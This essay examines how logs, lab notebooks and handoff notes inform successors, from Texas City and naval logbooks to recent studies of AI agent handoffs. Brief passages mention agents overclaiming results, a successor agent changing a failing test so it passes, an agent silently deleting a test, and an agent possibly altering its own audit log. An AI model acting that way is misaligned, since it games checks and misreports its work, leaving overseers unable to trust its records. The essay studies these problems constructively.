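According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), supervisors and operators poorly communicated critical information about the restart at the shift change, and BP had no rule on what to pass on. Houston had such rules, but people ignored them. A rule might not have helped much at Texas City either, since the CSB also found that staff there checked off requirements they had not met.

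A fuller entry might not have prevented the explosion. The tower's level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. Operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The CSB put most weight on years of cost-cutting and weak safety management, and warned that blaming the operators would miss those causes.

Managers went ahead with the restart even though staff had already reported faults in the level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve. An airline captain would have had to find out the status of each reported fault before take-off.

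### The day that began at noon

A log entry can be complete and correct but still mislead readers. The Battle of Trafalgar took place on the afternoon of 21 October 1805, but British ships' logs record it under 22 October.

The officers had not made a mistake, because Royal Navy logs used a nautical day that ran from noon to noon and took its date from the day on which it ended, as the Naval Marine Archive's *Nautical time and civil date* explains. Sailors worked out a ship's progress at noon, so it was convenient to end the log's day then. Each day's entry began with the afternoon and ended with the morning. The Admiralty had ordered its ships on 11 October to change to the ordinary, or civil, day, but the order reached the Mediterranean fleet too late for the battle. Nelson kept his private diary in civil time.

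Nautical and civil dates match in the morning, which makes mistakes in calculating intervals harder to spot. James Cook's 1770 journal dates his sighting of Australia to 6 a.m. on 19 April and his landing at Botany Bay to the afternoon of 29 April. By the civil calendar on board, he landed on 28 April. If he landed at 3 p.m., the true interval is nine days and nine hours, but a reader who subtracts the journal's dates gets ten days and nine hours.

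Cook sailed west from Britain without adjusting his date, so his ship's calendar was a day behind the one Australia uses now. For the landing, this difference cancels out the effect of the nautical day, so the modern date is also 29 April. A reader who checked only the date in a modern reference book would wrongly conclude that Cook used ordinary days.

Cook explained his convention at the start of his journal. Some American captains did the same decades later, when merchant ships still used nautical time. NOAA's *US Maury collection. Time and Date* quotes the 1854 log of the ship *Panther*, where the writer marks the switch with "March 4th civil time and March 5th sea time" and adds that he will keep to sea time until further notice. One such sentence is enough for someone who reads the log from the beginning, but someone who opens it in the middle won't see it.

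Modern logs have their own conventions. On a Coast Guard weather sheet, a visibility of 0 means less than 100 yards. On the navigation sheet, a blank means the value has not changed since the line above, whereas on another form it might mean that nobody checked. If a ship has no instrument to measure wind, the crew must tick a box to show that the wind speeds are estimates. Without the tick, an estimate of 18 knots would look exactly like a measurement. *Navigating the British Atlantic in the Eighteenth Century* makes the same point about old logbooks, whose numbers seem more precise than they are to anyone who doesn't know how sailors arrived at them.

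Agents' logs can easily have the same problem. A harness might stamp events in universal time while the agent writes "finished the import this evening" in the user's local time. Someone matching the two would look in the wrong part of the log.

### Automatic records and people's memories

Computers can now write much of the log, which avoids the gaps left when workers forget to make an entry or leave early. Bishop and colleagues merged such records with workers' own reports and measured how much false information each source introduced.

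The 13 participants, all students, played a ten-minute computer game set on a map loosely based on a hospital floor. For each of five patients, they had to fetch an item from a storeroom and then carry a series of messages to and from other characters. Halfway through, they had to do a two-minute memory puzzle. Nobody could finish in time. The players then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who knew nothing about the game.

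The game's automatic log recorded the exact time of every move between rooms and every item the player collected or delivered. The researchers deliberately kept the characters' speech out of it, so it often did not show what a patient was still waiting for. It also left out the player's plans. The players' reports covered both. On average, 35% of the clauses in a report were advice or lessons from experience, such as focusing on one patient at a time. But players seldom gave exact times and often misremembered names and places.

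Bishop and colleagues compared several ways of turning this material into a handoff report. In the simplest, a language model summarised the log and the player's report directly. In the most elaborate, a program first turned both accounts into a list of facts, labelled each with its source and marked contradictions. It also removed facts that later events had made out of date, such as a patient's need for medication she had since received. A language model then wrote the report from this list.

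The researchers gave each false statement a penalty based on the effort of searching for that information without a report. A combined score adds these penalties to the search effort the report failed to save, and counts the penalties three times because false statements send people to the wrong place. Both columns show medians, and lower is better.

| Report | Cost of false information | Combined cost |
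|---|---|---|
| Player's own report | 136 | 1,151 |
| Automatic log only | 0 | 275 |
| Log and report, merged step by step | 46 | 370 |
| Log and report, summarised directly | 180 | 773 |

Most of the errors in the merged reports came from players misremembering things the log had not recorded, so the log could not be used to correct them. The direct summaries repeated the players' mistakes and added false facts found in neither source.

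Although the merged reports saved more searching, the log alone did better on the combined score. That ranking depends partly on the threefold weight, which the researchers picked by hand. If a false lead does little harm, it makes sense to include what people remember. At a chemical plant, someone might prefer to leave out anything unconfirmed, or at least mark it. The merged reports did not mark it, because the final text left out the source labels that the program had tracked.

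GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, wrote all of these reports. When the researchers asked the newer GPT-5.6 Terra to summarize the same material directly, it produced no extra misinformation and saved more searching than any other method. A good enough model may therefore not need the step-by-step merging to be accurate, though merging still produces a list of facts that a person can inspect.

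The experiment favored the automatic log, which was always right, unlike the level gauge at Texas City. The costs are also estimates based on the game's map, since nobody took over the games. A real successor might have ignored a false lead or benefited from the advice, which the scoring gave no credit.

### An event log with a short note on top

A software developer who switches between coding agents faces another form of the Houston problem, because each agent keeps a history that the others can't read. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a tool that copies the visible conversation with every agent into one shared file.

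The file is append-only, so the program adds new events at the end and never changes old ones. Each event has an identifier, a time, an agent name and a project. Ordinary code copies the events, so the log does not depend on an agent deciding what to keep.

The program generates several short files from this log. One is an entry note for an agent that knows nothing about the project, and others list decisions and open tasks. Nobody edits these files directly. An agent that makes an important decision issues a command that adds it to the log, with the reason and pointers to the messages behind it. The program then regenerates the files. An open task stays on the list until an agent closes it, much as a fault stays open in an aircraft's log.

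The arrangement resembles a rough log and its fair copy, except that the rough log survives and the program can remake the copy at any time. It also fits Liu's finding that notes are more accurate when their writers can use the full record. A new agent reads the short files first and, if it needs more, requests part of the log, such as the last 20 events from one agent or the ten around a particular message.

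The program updates the short files whenever it adds an event, and a lock stops two agents from writing at once. These measures would not have helped the night inspector in Houston, who read the sheet before his colleague wrote on it. An agent that has already read the entry note will also miss a later change unless it rereads the note.

A larger gap is that the log contains what users and agents wrote to each other, but not the agents' actions, the results of those actions or the agents' private reasoning. This is nearly the reverse of the hospital game, where the log recorded actions but not conversation. If an agent deleted a test and never mentioned it, its successor would find no record of the deletion in the log.

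The evidence that the tool helps comes from one project, its own development. By 21 June 2026, dos Santos Filho reports, the log held 570 events and several agents had used it to review each other's work. All but eight events were ordinary messages, so the agents had recorded few decisions or tasks. About 120 events did not name the agent they came from, many of them from before the tool required it. The project did not compare these agents with agents that worked from a plain progress file, or measure how much work the shared log saved a successor.

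## Lab notebooks and engineering journals

Dos Santos Filho's shared log contains what agents wrote but not what they did. Scientists try to keep both in a laboratory notebook, a dated account of experiments written during the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) describes it as a record of "both physical and mental activity" in its *Guidelines for Scientific Record Keeping in the Intramural Research Program* (2008).

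### Rules for a notebook

NIH expects its researchers to record who did the work, what they did, and when, why and how they did it, along with the project, materials, findings, interpretation and next step. A ship's deck log shows who did what and when, but it usually leaves out the reasons, the interpretation and the next step.

Howard Kanare's 1985 book *Writing the Laboratory Notebook* is a well-known guide that NIH (2024) still listed as a reference in its training slides on electronic notebooks. *Excellence in Laboratory Notekeeping* (Ashcraft and Prabhakar, 2012) summarises the book for a research group at the University of Texas. An entry starts with the scientific problem and a plan, which preserves what the researcher originally intended. The researcher then records observations as they happen, without interpreting them. Interpretation goes in a separate section, where speculation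 is welcome, and a conclusion ends the entry.

In an invented example, a chemist suspects that plastic bottles are adding lead to her water samples:

> 3 March. Plan: Fill five plastic and five glass bottles from the same tap. Measure the lead after a day. Observations (micrograms per litre): Plastic 4.1, 4.3, 4.0, 4.2, 9.8. Glass 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 4.1, 4.3. The fifth plastic bottle has a scratched cap. Discussion: The plastic probably adds no lead. The 9.8 may come from the cap, or I may have touched the rim. I wanted to use distilled water, but the still is broken. Next: Repeat with five scratched caps.

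A running log of the same day would have the ten readings and their times, but not the two possible explanations for the 9.8 or the abandoned idea of using distilled water. Because she wrote the number down before deciding what it meant, someone who later finds that the caps are harmless can go back to it and look for another cause. If she had written only "one sample contaminated by its cap", that person would have her guess but not the reading.

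NIH (2014) asked researchers to record unsuccessful as well as successful studies, while Ashcraft and Prabhakar say only that failed experiments can go in the notebook. Published papers seldom include failed runs, and Magas, in *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks*, proposes collecting them from notebooks into a public dataset, because agents that help with science need to reason about failures too. The compaction prompt in Codex CLI has no instruction to record failed attempts. Reed College's *Laboratory Notebooks* suggests a second notebook for the key results and the big picture, so that students can leave the first one untidy. This resembles the division between a running log and a handoff note.

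As in a Coast Guard log, nobody may erase an entry in a lab notebook, and the writer initials and dates each correction. NIH gives both scientific and legal reasons for this. A notebook could prove that a researcher was the first to conceive of an invention and help refute a false accusation of misconduct. If the work might lead to a patent, someone who understands it but is not a co-inventor should periodically read and sign the entries. This reader might notice an unexplained step while the researcher can still explain it, a check that handoff notes rarely get.

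A lab notebook should generally let another scientist with the right training repeat the work. NIH suggests that researchers go back to an old notebook and ask whether they could easily repeat the experiment. University of Colorado Boulder's *The Laboratory Notebook* warns students that if they list values without their reasoning, they probably won't understand their own notes later. MIT's *Notes and Notebooks* lists missing details, such as equipment settings, among the most common problems. The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* tells researchers to explain acronyms, codes and unfamiliar jargon.

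These rules come from experience and the requirements of patent law. Unlike the hospital studies, they include no measurement of how much following them helps a notebook's reader.

### What never reaches the page

Even a careful notebook contains only what its writer can put into words and thinks worth writing. The sociologist Harry Collins calls the rest tacit knowledge and found a clear example among physicists trying to build a new kind of laser.

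The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser produces pulses of light from carbon dioxide at about normal air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971 there was a growing literature about it, and Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed staff at these laboratories and later at five in North America.

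Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Two people described failing to learn the job from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains one reason lasers built from a circuit diagram failed. A builder would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead from it to the top electrode. This matched the diagram, which doesn't show how long a lead should be, but the lead was too long, and its inductance, which slows sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to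 hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape by hand, a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

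Published articles are different from notebooks, and scientists often had reasons to withhold information from them. The early articles served mainly to claim credit, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Secrecy was only part of the reason, because the successful laboratories did not fully understand which features of their lasers mattered. Collins also warned that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was too new for physicists to have learned its tricks during their training.

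*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a later case in which the two sides worked together openly. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, is higher the more slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but for about 20 years nobody in the West could get above roughly 50 million. To measure Q, physicists hang the crystal in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and time the decay. Friction in the loop makes the result too low.

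A physicist from Moscow, whom Collins calls Chekhov, worked with a group in Glasgow. By watching him, the group learned to use a much shorter thread and to spend half as long pumping out the air before each trial run. Above all, they learned patience. They had tended to accept a value after a morning of consistent results, but Chekhov would keep making tiny changes for days. In June 1999, during his second visit, they measured a Q above 100 million.

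Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on:

- Concealed knowledge, which people keep secret or which a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience, where the expert does not realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge, which someone has to point to or demonstrate.
- Unrecognised knowledge, where the expert does something important out of habit and neither side notices.
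- Uncognizable knowledge, such as the ability to speak one's own language correctly without knowing how.

He puts the short thread and the shorter pumping time under the first two headings, so better notes might have conveyed both details. A published diagram did show a very short thread, but readers could easily assume the drawing was simplified.

The Moscow notebooks also settled one of the puzzles in Glasgow. Chekhov had left a piece of Russian sapphire there after his first visit, and the group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions without getting a high value. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks and found that he had misremembered the piece, which was not as good as he had told them.

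Writing can capture more of an agent's work than of a lab scientist's, because the agent acts through commands that the harness can store in full. But agents' notes have a problem much like mismatched salience. The agents in Liu's relay left out observations that would later have revealed a rule, because nobody yet knew that they mattered. An agent that continues from the full record can at least go back for such details, whereas Chekhov's patience was unlikely to appear in any Moscow notebook.

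### Private marks in Millikan's notebooks

Other notebook entries are written down but mean something different to an outsider. The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops rise and fall between metal plates. His 1913 paper gave results for 58 drops and stated that this was "not a selected group of drops" but all those he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days.

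His notebooks contain more drops than that, with comments beside them. On 15 March 1912 he wrote "Publish this surely" about one measurement and "Error high will not use" about another.

The historian Gerald Holton drew attention to these entries in *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978). When Millikan wrote them, he was arguing with the Austrian physicist Felix Ehrenhaft, who believed that charges smaller than the electron's existed. Holton argued that Millikan's prior belief in a single unit of charge guided his judgment of which drops to trust. The journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade went further and treated the case as misconduct in *Betrayers of the Truth* (1982).

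Two physicists who studied the notebooks were more lenient. Allan Franklin, in *Millikan's Published and Unpublished Data on Oil Drops* (1981), recalculated the charge with the omitted drops and got nearly the same value. Omitting them mainly made the result look more precise. David Goodstein, in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2001), argued that many of the omitted drops lacked a full set of measurements, and that the sentence about selection had a narrower meaning in context.

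The accusation that Millikan hid evidence against his theory therefore looks weak, but his published sentence, taken on its own, does not match his notebooks. We can't tell from the comments what he was thinking. "Error high" might mean that something had gone wrong with the apparatus that day, or only that the answer was not the one he expected. Millikan knew which he meant and had no reason to explain it in notes he was writing for himself.

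### Programmers who return to their own work

Programmers who return to their own unfinished work still have to reconstruct what they were doing. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber studied this in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), analysing 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers and surveying another 414.

The programmers began editing within a minute of returning in only about 10% of sessions, and they edited without first looking at other places in the code in only 7%. They were mostly rebuilding the context of the job, much like the successors in the handoff-debt experiment that had only the repository.

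Programmers in the survey described several cues that helped them. Some wrote notes or left comments in the code about what remained to be done. Others looked at their most recent changes. Some deliberately left an error in the code before stopping, so that the program would not run until they had dealt with it. Nobody has to remember to look for such an error, and it marks exactly where the work stopped. An agent could do the same by leaving a failing test for the next unfinished feature, although a successor without an explanation might change the test so that it passes instead of finishing the feature.

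### Turning notebooks into instructions for agents

Suppose a scientist gives her notebook to an agent and asks it to process her data. Her entries may include "The reading dropped sharply", "I'm not sure the second read is reliable" and "Try a fresh buffer next time". The agent should treat these differently, though all three appear together in the same informal prose.

In *Notes2Skills*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns a notebook into a skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. (This is a different Liu from the one who ran the relay experiments.) The system labels every instruction or warning, which they call a directive, as a fact, a judgment or a suggestion. A fact is something the notebook's author stated without hedging, a judgment is a tentative or qualitative assessment, and a suggestion is optional advice.

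The labels describe how sure the author was, not whether the author was right. Millikan's "will not use" is a firm statement, so it would probably be labeled a fact.

Liu and colleagues name two opposite errors. In uncertainty laundering, a tentative remark in the record becomes a firm statement or action, as when a scientist doubts the second read and the agent deletes it. In directive loss, a firm instruction is treated as just another opinion or disappears. For example, a scientist writes that part of a recording is invalid and should be removed, but the agent keeps it.

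The system first uses a language model to read the notebook in short segments and decide whether each one contains a directive, what kind it is and which label fits. Ordinary code then copies each directive into the skill, together with its label and the original sentence. An agent uses the skill to decide what to do with each data file, and a program checks its decisions. The program allows a drastic action, such as skipping a file, only when the notebook authorises it and the signal in the file supports it. Otherwise, the program usually marks the file for human review.

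For the first step, Liu and colleagues used 461 human-labelled segments: 201 from the informal Chinese and English notebooks of two senior researchers, 155 from notebooks that scientists had published online, and 105 from formal laboratory protocols. They tested three models on 87 of the segments. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 0.737 for detecting directives, but got all three answers about a segment right only 52% of the time. When models chose the wrong label, they mostly confused facts with judgments, the distinction that matters most for safety.

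The second step preserved all 149 directives that Liu and colleagues gave it, with their labels unchanged. Code that copies records should do this, so the result rules out copying errors but is not evidence that the labels were correct.

The third step used 48 files from three sessions with a nanopore, a tiny hole through which scientists measure an electric current. The agent could keep each file, mark it for review, raise the threshold for counting a signal, cut the recording off at a certain time, or skip the file. Experts had already decided the right action for each file. They chose review for 14 of 17 files in the first session, 20 of 22 in the second, and 4 of 9 in the third. The third session's notes were mostly firm statements.

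The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond what chance would produce. A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| What the agent used | First session (17 files) | Second session (22 files) | Third session (9 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw notebook, no skill | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Flat list of actions | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
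| Flat list, with checks | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Notes2Skills file, without checks | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Notes2Skills file, with checks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| The same, with directives that a model had extracted | 0.51 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

With the raw notebook or the flat list, the agent did badly on the first two sessions, and in the second session it marked none of the 20 doubtful files for review. With the checks added to the flat list, it marked every file in the last two sessions for review, which is safe but ignores what the scientist said firmly. Only the full system did reasonably well on all three sessions.

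The labels alone did not achieve this. The Notes2Skills file did poorly everywhere without the checks, and the flat list also showed the agent each directive's certainty label and original wording. Results improved when a program enforced what the labels allowed, using fields that the flat list lacked. But the agent also received more cautious instructions whenever the checks were on, so the experiment cannot separate the program's effect from the prompt's. The comparison also put the flat list at a disadvantage, because its prompt told the agent to choose the most severe action when several applied.

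Some results went against the system. On the third session, the raw notebook and the flat list both beat it, though the flat list's lead was only one file (eight of nine correct, against seven). A more serious problem is that all the good results used directives that people had checked. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the directives, agreement fell to about chance on two of the three sessions. The model found nearly all the real directives but also extracted many false ones, which the later steps preserved. In the second session, only about a third of the directives it extracted were real.

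The study covered only three sessions with one type of instrument and one fairly old model, and it measured agreement with experts rather than how often tentative remarks were recorded as facts. Liu and colleagues want a test on new recordings that weren't used to write or tune the rules. For now, their results suggest that it helps to keep a scientist's doubts attached to her notes, but that an agent can't yet be trusted to identify those doubts by itself.

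### A notebook beside an automatic log

Agents can also write the notebook themselves. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *K-Dense BYOK* that overclaiming was the most common failure in their earlier benchmark of nine leading models on real scientific requests, affecting 31.4% of assessments. An agent that overclaims will probably do so in its notebook too. Their free research assistant, also called K-Dense BYOK, therefore keeps two records. The agent, Kady, writes a notebook of what it thought it was doing, and the software around it records what it did.

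The notebook follows many of the old rules. Each entry is a hypothesis, method, observation, decision or note, and can include a level of confidence. An observation can point to a hypothesis that it supports or refutes, so a reader can see which hypotheses are still open. Kady cannot erase an entry. To correct one, it adds a replacement, and the original stays visible with a line through it.

Kady has no tool for writing to the other record. The software adds one line for each action, with the time, the model, the inputs and the files read or changed. It also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes.

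In an invented case, Kady graphs patients' recovery times and notes that the treated group recovered faster. The next day it corrects a mistake in its script and redraws the graph under the same file name. The earlier entry still cites the graph, but the graph's lines have changed. The software detects the file's new fingerprint and marks the citation as stale. Residents who copy yesterday's text into today's note get no such warning.

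The software also labels how certain each link between an action and a file change is, roughly as a notebook separates fact from judgment. A link is "observed" if the software detected the action changing the file, and "inferred" if two actions overlapped and either might have made the change. If the only evidence is the model's statement, the link is "declared", and the software never upgrades it.

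The separation between the two records may not be secure. Kady runs commands with the researcher's own permissions, and the log is an ordinary text file in the project folder, so an agent might be able to alter it. The log also omits work that the researcher sends to rented computers, and the software detects only which files differ after a command runs, not what happens inside it.

Brueckner and colleagues compared their system with two commercial research platforms on 20 scientific tasks. Their system scored highest on both scientific quality and how easily someone else could check and repeat the work. They ran the comparison themselves, and the files given to the AI judge revealed which system had produced them. The judge scored the finished files, not the notebook or the log, so the result isn't evidence that either record helps a successor.

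The largest gap is that the log does not record the versions of the software libraries a script used. As TEA laser builders would recognise, such details usually seem unimportant until somebody else tries to run the script. Brueckner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. All of them listed the software they needed, and the researchers could install it. Only 1,203 ran to the end without an error, and 879 of those gave the original result. The most common cause of failure was a library that was missing or would not load.

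## How the next reader misreads a note

When a script stops with an error, its reader knows that something is missing from the record. A note that contains the fact she needs can still mislead her, often without any visible error. She may accept the writer's explanation of the fact too readily, or give the fact the wrong weight because of how the writer phrased it. She may follow an instruction without knowing its purpose. Or the fact may have stopped being true since the writer recorded it.

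### Taking over the writer's conclusion

In the emergency departments of US Veterans Affairs hospitals, triage staff write a short reason for the visit before the doctor sees the patient. For someone with known heart failure who arrives short of breath, they may write only "shortness of breath" or may mention the heart failure too. Researchers compared the two kinds of note using records of about 100,000 such patients from 2011 to 2018. Staff mentioned heart failure in only a few thousand visits, according to NEJM Clinician. In those visits, doctors were a third less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung, which also causes breathlessness, as UCLA Health reports in *"Anchoring bias" can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians for deadly conditions*.

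All these patients had heart failure, so the label was true, but it probably delayed some diagnoses. Patients with and without the label turned out to have clots equally often within 30 days. Doctors would have been right to test labelled patients less if staff had mentioned heart failure mainly in typical cases, but then those patients would have had fewer clots.

In anchoring, people start from the first information they get and adjust too little afterwards. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates this from confirmation bias, which affects how people search for evidence or judge it. A predecessor's conclusion seems able to cause both. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught beginners to make ten diagnoses from electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. The students then listed every feature they saw on new tracings, each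 with a suggested diagnosis that was either correct or plausible but wrong. The suggestions strongly influenced what they reported seeing, much as Holton thought Millikan's expectations guided which oil drops he trusted.

The researchers told some of the students that the answer had to be one of three named diagnoses, hoping they would weigh the alternatives. This did not reduce the effect, so listing rival explanations in a handoff note may not protect its reader either.

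A wrong suggestion doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave six invented referral letters to medical students on hospital placements. Two letters gave only the patient's main complaint, two added the correct diagnosis and two added a wrong one. The 39 students in the analysis scored 0.46 out of 1 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The students were about equally confident with all three kinds of letter.

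The suggestions did narrow the students' thinking. Students listed an average of 1.85 alternative diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. A shorter list may do no harm at first, but a doctor who has already considered another explanation can turn to it more easily if the patient gets worse.

Staal and colleagues suspect that beginners resist wrong suggestions because they reason more deliberately than experienced doctors. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect on accuracy. Only 11 to 16 students saw each version of each letter, and the results varied widely. For example, students recognised a skin infection most often when the letter wrongly suggested a blood clot in the leg.

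In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, doctors in specialist training judged eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. They leaned towards the suggestion, scoring better when it was correct. Some saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and others saw the reverse. A run of wrong suggestions did not make them more sceptical of the next. If this holds for handoffs, a successor may go on trusting a colleague whose notes have been wrong before.

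KC and Budathoki saw coding agents adopt a predecessor's mistaken interpretation, but did not count how often this happened. Nobody seems to have repeated the referral-letter experiment with agents, giving them the same half-finished work with a correct explanation, a wrong one or none. This would be easier with agents than with doctors, because a researcher can start any number of copies from identical files, with no memory of earlier cases.

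### Swayed by the wording

Doctors sometimes express irritation with a patient when they hand over care. Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the listener in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*. They took real handoffs about Black patients in which the outgoing doctor had stereotyped, blamed or doubted the patient or the family, wrote a neutral version of each, and recorded both. At two US academic medical centres, 169 residents and senior medical students each listened to three handoffs, with the version chosen at random. After each one, they answered a multiple-choice question about the patient's care, rated their attitude to the patient and wrote down three key points.

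The disparaging versions changed listeners' attitudes. The average rating for adult patients was 25.9 on a scale from 9 to 45, compared with 28.5 after the neutral versions, and listeners also rated children and their families lower. After a disparaging handoff, 53% of listeners' responses included a subjective or biased remark among the key points, such as that a patient was grouchy, compared with 14% after a neutral one.

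The effect on memory is less certain. Listeners answered 88% of the questions correctly after disparaging handoffs and 92% after neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only handoffs that blamed someone had a significant effect, with 77% correct against 93%. After handoffs that expressed doubt, listeners did slightly better than after the neutral versions.

Even the result for blame may not be due to attitude. One of the two blamed patients was a woman with diabetes, and the question was what to do once her blood sugar fell below 300. The answer was to let her eat. In the disparaging version, the doctor said "You can let her eat if she's bugging you". In the neutral version, he told the listener to lift the ban on food and order her a diet. The disparaging wording sounds more like advice about an annoying patient than a medical instruction, so a listener might forget it without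 thinking any less of her. The disparaging versions were also 16 seconds longer on average, and Wesevich and colleagues acknowledge that the more casual language in those versions could have affected recall.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent works less carefully after reading a note that disparages a customer or a colleague's code. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how clearly a note must state a restriction before the next agent obeys it. In its 36 scenarios, agents pass on both useful facts and private ones. For example, the person arranging a meeting needs to know that someone is busy at three o'clock, but not that the appointment is with an immigration lawyer.

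In one experiment, the handoff always included the private detail, and the researchers varied only the restriction attached to it. They counted how often the next agent revealed the detail in 48 runs.

| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A polite request to consider not disclosing it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
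| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts cover exact phrases and close equivalents. A second method, which also caught paraphrases, found more leaks overall but the same pattern. The polite request worked nearly as well as the order, so a restriction apparently doesn't have to be stern. Even the politest request mentions disclosure, whereas "use discretion" leaves the reader to work out what is private and what to do about it.

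A restriction can also disappear while the fact it covers survives. Wang and colleagues had models summarise the discussions, then had another model score how much of each restriction and fact remained, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). When GPT-5-mini was limited to 25 words, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.69 for restrictions but stayed at 0.99 or above for facts. The other two models lost more. Across the three models, 25% to 39% of the restrictions were missing altogether, but none of the facts were. The restrictions included hedges such as "not confirmed", so this is one way uncertainty laundering can happen.

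Most handoff notes get far more than 25 words, and with 40 words GPT-5-mini still scored 0.92 for restrictions. But notes are also summarized more than once. Over three chained handoffs, with each agent recalling only part of the earlier material, the score for restrictions fell by a further 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek. Leaks did not rise steadily, because later summaries sometimes lost the private detail too.

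In a test, relabelling the same text as instructions made little difference to whether models dropped the restrictions in it. This suggests that mistaking restrictions for background commentary is not the main reason models drop them.

Handoffs that listed who was allowed to see each fact worked much better. With these lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 runs, and Qwen leaked in four. However, the researchers had filled in the lists from the correct answers. When they deliberately reversed the lists, the three models obeyed the wrong lists too, leaking in 44, 38 and 35 of the runs, about as often as with no restriction.

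Even without a handoff, an agent that read the full discussion, including the restrictions, leaked the detail in 20 of 48 runs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. All the scenarios were invented and in English.

The wording changed the reader's behaviour in both studies, but probably for different reasons. Remembering the insult seems to have made the doctors forget some of the medical facts, although the evidence for that is thin. The agents still had the private fact intact, but did not treat a vague hint as an instruction.

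### Missing what an instruction is for

An instruction fits the situation its writer expected. Suppose the note for the library's new database reads, "Import the loan history on Sunday." The writer chose Sunday because the branches are closed and nobody is borrowing books. If one branch starts opening on Sundays, a successor who doesn't know the reason will run the import while people are borrowing books. The successor also won't realize that the import could run on a Monday when the branches are closed for a public holiday.

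Armies try to prevent this with a statement of the commander's intent, which tells subordinates what an operation is meant to achieve so that they can improvise when the plan fails. In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested how well this works. Four US Army battalion commanders each wrote orders for a simulated operation, including a statement of intent, and passed them to their four company commanders.

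The researchers then presented each battalion with two surprises. In one, something stopped the companies from completing their task, though they could still serve the commander's larger purpose. In the other, the companies succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do, and the company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do. According to Shattuck and Woods, the statements of intent contained enough information to guide the company commanders.

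This gave 32 responses to compare. The battalion commanders judged that 17 (53%) matched their intent, which Shattuck and Woods thought was generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had chosen the expected action only because he misread the situation. In three others, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 responses (34%) matched.

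The 34% figure is harsh, because commanders state their intent so that subordinates can choose their own means, and a battalion commander is arguably the best judge of whether a different decision still serves his purpose. Removing only the three lucky matches leaves 14 of 32, or 44%. These percentages are rough, because they come from 16 company commanders in four battalions. Some had worked for their battalion commander for a week and others for up to 21 months, but those who had served longer did not clearly do better.

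Company commanders who matched the intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and considered how to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally did not mention the statement, and some kept to their assigned task even when events nearby put the larger goal at risk.

The statements were also part of the problem. Officers learn to include the purpose, the method and the desired end state, but the method was often so detailed that it amounted to a list of steps, which is no help once something unexpected blocks one of them. Shattuck and Woods also note that subordinates often have to interpret a commander's intent later and in a different context from the one in which he wrote it. A note for an agent's next session has the same problem. "Import the loan history on Sunday" could become wrong if opening hours change, so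 "Import the loan history while no branch is open" would be a better instruction.

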